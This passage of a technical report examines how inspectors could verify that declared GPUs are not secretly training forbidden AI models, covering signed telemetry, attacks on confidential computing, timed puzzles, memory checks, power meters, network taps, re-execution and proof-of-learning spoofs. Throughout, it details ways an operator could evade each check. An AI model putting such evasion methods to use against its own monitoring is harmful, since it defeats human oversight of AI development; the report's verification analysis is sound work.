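- A key in the hardware has to sign the readings before they travel to the inspector. The signature should cover a nonce, so that the operator can't send old readings from a permitted job.
- The server has to start the monitoring software securely and attest to it. Otherwise the operator could replace the classifier with one that labels everything as inference.

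A signed kernel trace would need the same three parts and a protected place to collect the records. The amount of data is not the main obstacle. Nine four-byte readings a second come to about 3 MB per GPU per day. Zhou and colleagues' 10 MB of raw trace per training step would come to about 430 GB a day at one step every two seconds. A server can hash data hundreds of times faster than that and send the inspector only the signed hashes.

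As of early December 2026, no GPU maker appears to sign usage readings or kernel traces.

Confidential mode comes closer to what is needed. Gu and colleagues report that the GPU's firmware and driver exchange encrypted messages in this mode. If NVML readings travel this way, which seems likely, the host could not change them before they reached an approved monitor inside an attested virtual machine. The monitor could then sign them with a key that the host cannot read, and no new chip would be needed.

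With this shortcut, the operator's program and the inspector's monitor would have to run in the same virtual machine, because a GPU belongs to only one. Only the approved operating system would separate them, and a flaw in it could let the program reach the monitor's key. A separate security processor on the GPU that signed the readings itself would avoid this, but NVIDIA would have to build it or write its firmware.

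### Attacks on the protected hardware

Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies that found flaws in the processor side of confidential computing, in Intel's and AMD's versions. Breaking the processor's protection is enough to defeat the whole arrangement, because the virtual machine has full control of the GPU and would hold the profiler's signing key. The usual defence is to update the firmware or the processor's internal code. An inspector can use attestation to require recent versions, but updates arrive only after someone has reported the flaw.

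Gu and colleagues also examined the six routes by which data passes between the virtual machine and the GPU, and found weaknesses of varying severity on five. On one route, for example, the contents of commands were encrypted but some of the information that manages them was not, so an attacker on the host could reorder or drop commands. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA before publishing. They could not assess the sixth route, which CUDA uses to launch kernels and move data, because its code is closed. That route matters most to an inspector, because the work that a trace describes passes through it.

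Physical attacks are a bigger problem for inspections than for cloud customers. A cloud company would risk its business by tampering with its own servers, whereas an operator hiding a forbidden training run has a motive to tamper, physical possession of the machines, and time. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys from machines with Intel's and AMD's protection, including Intel attestation keys, and showed that this also undermines the protection of NVIDIA's GPUs.

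Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to stop such physical attacks. NVIDIA aims to stop more of them. Nertney and Mandakolathur say confidential computing should withstand "basic physical attacks", including devices attached to memory and other connections, and exclude only sophisticated attacks. But the processor makers' encryption protects the server's memory, so NVIDIA's goal depends on companies that do not promise to meet it. Attacks on the GPU itself are harder because its memory sits in the same package as the chip, and Gu and colleagues expect that opening the package would probably destroy it.

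Every server has its own keys, so an operator would have to repeat the physical work on each one. At eight GPUs per server, the 700 GPUs in the example fill 88 servers. A team with the right equipment could do the work in a few weeks, but more people would know the secret, and the work might leave marks on the machines. An operator with a stolen key could sign false reports until someone discovered the theft and NVIDIA or the processor maker revoked the key's certificate. An agreement that relies on attestation would therefore also need tamper-evident seals or enclosures for the servers.

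## What can an inspector check without trusting the operator's software?

The operator can change any record on its own machines, but it can't change how much time and power a computation needs on a given chip, or what the correct result is. An inspector can test each of these from outside. Timed challenges give the GPU a task and measure how long the answer takes. Power meters measure the electricity a server draws, and network taps measure the data it sends and receives. Re-execution repeats a sample of the declared work and compares the results.

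| Deception | Timed challenges | Meters and taps | Re-execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited records | Show that a deleted job still occupies the GPU | Show activity that the trace leaves out | Gives a reference trace for comparison |
| Renamed kernels | Reveal nothing, unless training needs more memory than the declared job | Reveal training across servers by its traffic | Shows that the declared requests need less GPU time than the trace contains |
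| Stored or simulated trace | Show whether the GPU is busy, but not with what | Show power and traffic that don't fit the trace | Exposes made-up answers, but not old requests run again |
| Decoy job | Reveal a second job on a GPU that the inspector challenges | Reveal jobs on any machine behind the meter or tap | Reveals nothing about undeclared work |

### Puzzles with a known solving time

Monfared and colleagues designed four tests for the hardest case, in which the operator may have modified both the host and the GPU's firmware. In three of them, the inspector sends the GPU a puzzle built around a fresh random value and times the answer, which comes late if another job is using the GPU. The answer must also be correct, so the operator's software can't pass by simply replying at the right moment.

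The first is a hash puzzle, in which the GPU has to find an input whose hash falls below a target number. The only known method is to try one input after another. If each try succeeds with probability p, the search takes 1/p tries on average. The hash function, Argon2, needs about 1 MB of memory per thread in these experiments, which makes the puzzle hard to solve quickly on hardware with less memory bandwidth than a GPU.

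Solving time depends so much on luck that a single late answer means little. The times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the inspector has to add up the times for many puzzles. With 20 puzzles and a 5% rate of false alarms, the paper's formula puts the limit at about 1.39 times the expected total. If a job halved the GPU's hashing speed, the total would exceed that limit about 93% of the time.

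The sequential puzzle's solving time depends far less on luck. The GPU squares a number about a million times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number N after each squaring. Every squaring needs the previous result, so extra cores don't speed up a single puzzle, and the only known shortcut requires the prime factors of N. The GPU solves hundreds of puzzles side by side. On a T4, an older and smaller data-center GPU, solving 256 puzzles took 5.216 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds, so even a 2% delay would stand out.

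The matrix puzzle uses the tensor cores, the parts of the chip that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The GPU multiplies pairs of random-looking matrices, A and B, until the hash of a product, C, meets a target. To check that C equals AB without repeating the multiplication, the inspector picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. A wrong product passes five such rounds with probability at most 1 in 32. For matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, the five rounds take about 2,000 times less arithmetic than the multiplication.

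The next table shows the average time per test when a language model was running on the same GPU.

| Job sharing the GPU | Sequential puzzles on a T4 | Matrix puzzle on an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.13 s | 2.26 s |
| TinyLlama, 2 GB | 6.87 s (+34%) | 3.00 s (+33%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 9 GB | 9.25 s (+80%) | 3.80 s (+68%) |
| Llama-2, 12 GB | 6.04 s (+18%) | No test |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 48 GB | No test | 4.69 s (+107%) |

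The hash puzzle also slowed down on the T4, more with Qwen2.5-7B than with TinyLlama. But the delay doesn't measure the size of the hidden job. Llama-2 used the most memory on the T4 and delayed the sequential puzzles least, presumably because it made less use of the cores they need. All the competing jobs served models, so the experiments show that a late answer can reveal a second program but not whether that program is training.

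The baseline is also uncertain. In another experiment with the same matrix size and difficulty setting, an H100 with no competing job averaged 1.32 seconds instead of 2.26. That gap is as large as the slowdown from Qwen2.5-7B. An inspector would have to measure the normal time on the same GPU model, with the same software and puzzle, before calling an answer late.

### What the puzzles cost and how to fool them

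A puzzle detects other jobs by competing with them for the GPU's resources, so it slows down honest jobs too. Over ten minutes of continuous testing, Monfared and colleagues found a noticeable loss of output and a "non-trivial" increase in power for all three puzzles. Occasional tests take much less GPU time. Twenty matrix puzzles an hour would take about 45 seconds, or 1.25% of the hour.

An honest server that is answering customers will also solve the puzzles late, so they are only useful on GPUs that the operator has declared idle or agreed to pause. They would work well against an operator that reports 700 idle GPUs and trains on them, but not if the operator has time to stop the covert job first.

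The operator could also forward the puzzle to an idle GPU. Monfared and colleagues try to prevent this by using small rounding differences between GPU models as a fingerprint. They acknowledge that an identical GPU could still answer, because the fingerprint identifies only the chip's model. A site with 1,000 H100s could therefore keep one free to solve puzzles for the others, and forwarding a puzzle across the building would add only microseconds to the seconds it takes to solve. The inspector can counter this by challenging all 1,000 at once, because a GPU solving two puzzles will take about twice as long.

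### Testing what is in the GPU's memory

The fourth test checks whether a block of data is still in the GPU's own memory. The inspector sends 60 GB of random data, which the operator has to keep there. At an unpredictable moment, the inspector sends a new random value, and the GPU has to compute a hash that depends on both the value and the stored data. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for another job, the GPU has to fetch it over a much slower link.

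In 550 test runs on an H100, Monfared and colleagues measured a gap of more than 350 milliseconds between the two cases. An inspector can easily detect this gap remotely, since the network in their remote test added about 25 milliseconds and varied by about 1 millisecond. When Qwen2.5-72B ran beside the test, the model's 48 GB and the test's 60 GB of random data together exceeded the GPU's 96 GB, so part of the data spilled into host memory and the answers came visibly later.

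Challenges came at random intervals of up to two minutes, or about 1,440 a day. An operator that moved the data out 1% of the time would have about a one in two million chance of going undetected for a day.

This test uses almost no extra power and hardly slows the jobs that still fit, but it takes up most of the memory, leaving 20 GB on an 80 GB H100. The 8-billion-parameter example model would fit with about three long requests instead of 32, so an honest operator would lose most of its serving capacity. The inspector could instead use only enough random data to fill the memory that the declared job leaves free. The server with 32 long requests needs 50 GB, so 30 GB of random data would leave no space for a second program. But the operator might exaggerate how much memory its server needs, and a small LoRA job could fit into the difference.

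Monfared and colleagues describe all four tests as heuristic indicators, not proof of what a GPU computed. They set no formal thresholds and did not measure how often the tests would flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one. They also leave open how an operator who knew the tests would adapt.

### Filling all the memory with random data

A more ambitious proposal is to fill every GPU, the host's memory and the disks with random data, then ask for randomly chosen pieces back. Random data can't be compressed, so a machine that returns every piece correctly and on time has no room for anything else. This would erase a covert job's weights and optimizer averages. The inspector has to send the data or have the machine generate it with a deliberately slow function. Otherwise the operator could store only the short seed used to generate the data and recompute any piece on request.

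The operator could keep part of the data on another machine and fetch each piece when the inspector asks for it. A server reads a piece from its own main memory in about 0.1 microseconds, and from another server over a fast data-center network in one to two microseconds. An inspector whose network delay varies by a millisecond can't detect that difference. The inspector would need to put a timing device beside the server or disconnect the server from the network during the test.

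Filling the memory also takes a long time. In a first test by the engineering company Amodo Design, wiping one rack reportedly took about a day and left more than 100 TB of flash storage unwiped, because disks contain spare capacity that the host can't normally reach. Wiping only GPU and host memory would take tens of minutes. An agreement could require servers without disks, but honest operators would still have to stop serving and reload their models after each test.

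### Power meters

A meter on a server's power cable takes its reading without help from the driver. In the smart-plug comparison mentioned earlier, Rahman and Tajdari collected 13,571 pairs of readings over the 49 workloads, one from NVML and one for the whole desktop computer. For the 13 workloads without any disguise, including an idle computer, the best fit was

wall power ≈ 0.97 × GPU power reported by NVML + 76 W.

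The slope was nearly 1, so each extra watt in NVML's reading corresponded to almost one extra watt at the wall. The typical error was 38 W.

With the 36 disguised training workloads included, the slope rose to 1.50 and the typical error to 62 W. Some disguises kept the computer's processor busy, and in four families of these the computer drew 180 to 230 W more than the GPU reported, compared with 68 to 80 W more for ordinary AI and scientific jobs. NVML reads only the GPU, so it missed this activity. A meter can therefore reveal some disguises even if the GPU's readings are genuine.

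The comparison used one GPU and an untampered driver, so it shows how closely genuine readings should agree but not how well the meter would catch false ones. A false reading would have to be large to stand out in any single second, but an H100 can draw about 700 W, so a simulated serving trace could be wrong by hundreds of watts if the GPU is idle or covertly training.

Meters cost little compared with GPUs, and the main question is where to put them. Data-center servers usually have several power supplies on separate feeds, so the inspector has to meter them all. A meter on the building's supply is harder to bypass and also covers undeclared machines. But a site with 1,000 GPUs draws more than a megawatt, so a single GPU accounts for less than 0.1% of the reading.

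An operator could also shape a GPU's power draw to match the workload it claims to be running. In an informal experiment in 2026, a program trained a small neural network on one GPU while the power draw followed a chosen curve between about 100 and 250 W. The program split the matrix multiplications into narrower or wider pieces, which use fewer or more of the GPU's cores, and still computed the correct gradients. The experiment shows that a power curve typical of serving doesn't prove that a GPU is serving a model, but it doesn't show how much efficiency a large training run would lose by using this method.

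### Taps on the network

A network tap is a splitter in an optical fibre that sends part of the light to a recorder. The recorder can't keep everything, because a single 400-gigabit-per-second link carries 4.3 petabytes a day. It can compute a hash of each block of traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector. The operator stores the traffic or keeps what it needs to reproduce it. The inspector later asks for a few blocks at random and checks them against the hashes to confirm that the operator has not changed them. Customers' prompts could stay at the site, in a closed room with equipment that both sides have examined.

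Even without reading the traffic, an inspector can tell serving from training across servers by its volume, as in the earlier comparison of half a megabyte with 480 GB a minute. The inspector could also cap each server's traffic. At 10 MB/s, sending 16 GB of gradients would take 27 minutes, about 800 times as long as the 2.0-second training step.

But an evader wouldn't send full gradients. About 20 separate groups of GPUs trained the language model Covenant-72B, exchanging updates only once every 30 steps and compressing them 146-fold. For the example model, such an update is about 220 MB. Two servers under the 10 MB/s cap would need 22 seconds to exchange updates after each minute of training, so the run would take about a third longer instead of 800 times as long. A cap of 100 KB/s would make the run roughly 37 times slower and still leave more than ten times the bandwidth the example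 server needs for text. But a service that generates video could not work under that cap.

A cap also makes memory wipes more useful. After a wipe, the covert job has to reload 48 GB of weights and optimizer averages, which takes 80 minutes at 10 MB/s.

A network tap records only the traffic that crosses it. Training that stays inside one server sends no gradient traffic over the links outside, and a LoRA job can run on a single GPU. Its finished adapter is about 71 MB, which would pass through the 10 MB/s cap in about seven seconds. The inspector could also tap the networks inside the servers, but these are much faster and more expensive to record. The operator might also use a radio link or a cable that the inspector has not found, so the method depends on a physical search of the site.

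### Rerunning a sample of the work

Taps and meters show how much work a server did, while re-execution tests whether it did the work the operator claims. For a serving job, the operator records each prompt, the answer, a hash of the model's weights and the random numbers used to choose the tokens. The inspector picks some requests at random, runs them again and compares the new answers with the recorded ones.

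Rerunning can take much less time than the original work, because a checker already has the whole answer and can process it in one pass, as in prefill. For a prompt of 6,137 tokens and an answer of 412, this takes the example GPU about 0.26 seconds, compared with at least 2 seconds for the original decode steps alone.

The time a rerun takes is evidence too. If the requests declared for one hour take only six minutes to rerun on the same GPU model with the same batch sizes, the operator has to explain the other 54 minutes of activity in the trace. This is a strong test for renamed kernels, because renaming a kernel doesn't create any requests. If the operator invents requests and answers to fill the hour, it has to run a model to produce answers that will pass the rerun, and that uses the GPU time it wanted for training.

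Training is harder to check because each step starts from the weights and optimizer averages that the previous step produced. For the example model, these take up 48 GB in the compact setup. Saving them after every step would take 2 petabytes a day, so the operator would save them every 1,000 steps, or about every 33 minutes. That reduces the storage to about 2 TB a day, but the inspector has to rerun 33 minutes of training to check one interval.

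A rerun may also differ slightly from the original even if nobody cheated. Computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the batch size, the software library and the GPU. The operator can record these settings, or use software that always adds in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, reportedly loses about 5% in speed by doing this, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek says the slowdown is minimal. Critics reply that one uncontrolled component in a training system can prevent an exact match, and that any software update may introduce one. Inference is easier to reproduce, because each request starts from the same fixed weights.

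### Proof-of-learning and the spoofs against it

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the best-known attempt to verify training by re-execution, allowed for these small differences, and attackers exploited the allowance. The scheme was meant to let developers show that they had trained a model and not stolen it. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used. The verifier reruns some of the intervals, chiefly those in which the weights changed most, and accepts the record if each rerun ends close enough to the saved weights. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much work as training.

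Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) disproved this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. An attacker who already has the final weights can make up the earlier ones, then adjust the training data slightly until each rerun lands within the tolerance. This takes less computation than honest training. In *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023), some of whom had worked on the original proposal, report attacks that need even less computation and work under more verifier settings. They conclude that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

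An operator under inspection could use the same trick as a model thief, for a different reason. The operator could secretly train a forbidden model, then invent a permitted training history that shows less computation or different data.

Later researchers tried to leave forgers less freedom. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud require the developer to commit to the random seed before training, so that the developer can't search for a convenient one afterwards. A model also briefly memorizes the data it has just seen, so a verifier can test whether a saved version really trained on the declared batch. These checks caught every attack then published against proof-of-learning, though new attacks might still succeed. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh tried to remove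 the need for a tolerance. They trained in higher precision, recorded how certain numbers were rounded, and got exact matches between three types of GPU, but only for networks of up to 117 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than today's large models.

Baker and colleagues say in an appendix to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that it is unclear which constraints on a declared training run would rule out spoofs. An agreement could fix the starting weights, the order of the data and the optimizer's settings, but each rule also limits honest developers, who often change these during a run.

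Checking that a job was only inference looks easier. A 2026 proposal by Reuter and colleagues requires the operator to show that every output follows from approved code and weights, a small input and a limited amount of computation. An inference request with 8,192 tokens of context has about 33 KB of input. Reproducing a training step requires the current training state, which is 48 GB for the example model, about 1.5 million times as much. Even a LoRA job's state, at about 0.2 GB, is thousands of times too large.

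### Who controls the rerunning machine

If the rerun takes place on the operator's hardware, the operator can cheat by having the machine look up the declared answer in a log and return it without computing anything. Withholding the declared answer from the machine helps only if the inspector has also cut the machine off from the operator's records.

An inspector who brings the hardware can trust the result, but the operator then has to load its model and its customers' prompts onto a rival's computer. Limiting how much data can leave that computer protects the model well, since the example model's 16 GB would take about four years to leak through a hidden channel carrying 1 kilobit per second. But the same channel carries 11 MB a day, enough to leak a company's most valuable source code.

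Each side could instead run the same sample on a machine it controls, with both machines inside a sealed room. Only a short result, such as "match" or "no match", would leave the room, and each side would get a copy of everything sent out. Neither side would have to trust the other's machine, but different equipment would have to produce the same arithmetic results, and a disagreement would not show which machine was wrong. This is another reason to want exact reruns, since the two sides could dispute every borderline case if small differences were allowed.

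A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a shared machine. It proves mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private inputs. zkLLM, a system that Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, took about 803 seconds on a GPU to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. If 1% of records are false, checking 299 samples gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, which would take 2.8 days on one GPU at that speed. A large site could spare that much GPU time, but a proof covers only the computation the operator submits, so it can't detect undeclared work elsewhere.

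### Early warning or supplementary evidence?

Re-execution can establish what one piece of work was, but someone has to choose which work to re-execute. Researchers disagree about whether to base that choice on workload classification, which identifies the kind of job from a trace or from readings such as power. Baker and colleagues treat it as coarse evidence that supplements other checks, while others would make it the main early warning in a layered system.

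The first group has good reasons for caution. The operator can forge a trace or shape a power curve, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier missed most LoRA disguises designed with knowledge of it. False alarms can also help a cheater. After investigating dozens of them, inspectors may start to dismiss every warning, and an operator could provoke extra alarms to speed this up. Inspectors also can't use classification to settle finer questions, such as whether the operator is serving an approved model.

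Supporters of early warning reply that an alarm is meant to start an inspection, so it doesn't have to prove anything. The readings cost almost nothing to collect and don't reveal the model or its data, while stronger checks may take years to build. Rahman and Tajdari add that an evader would have to fool the chip's readings, the server's meter and the building's meter all at once. Some evidence also suggests that a classifier can recognize jobs it has never seen. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a system that learned only from the power readings of Llama models in training. It placed Qwen training close to the Llama examples, and both inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image model, much further away. BERT, an older language model, was near the boundary. The paper calls the method a complementary pathway.

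Much of this disagreement depends on what happens after an alarm. In the earlier example, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would flag about 40 of 1,000 GPUs in one scan, most of them wrongly. If each flag leads to a 30-minute rerun on one GPU, the total is 20 GPU-hours, or 0.08% of the site's daily capacity, so false alarms hardly matter. The system would be unworkable if each flag instead required a visit by a team of inspectors. Classification is therefore more useful as an early warning once flags can be followed up with re-execution that uses little compute.

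The two sides may also have different adversaries in mind. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* proposes GPU readings as a measurement layer that policy could build on. Its model is Galmon, a volunteer project that monitors Europe's Galileo navigation satellites, but the paper notes that nobody was trying to fool those volunteers with false signals. A cloud company watching its tenants can also trust its readings, so early warning makes sense there today. In an inspection between states, the operator supplies the trace, so the lack of an alarm from a classifier is weak evidence unless the inspector runs the classifier on readings from their own meters and taps.
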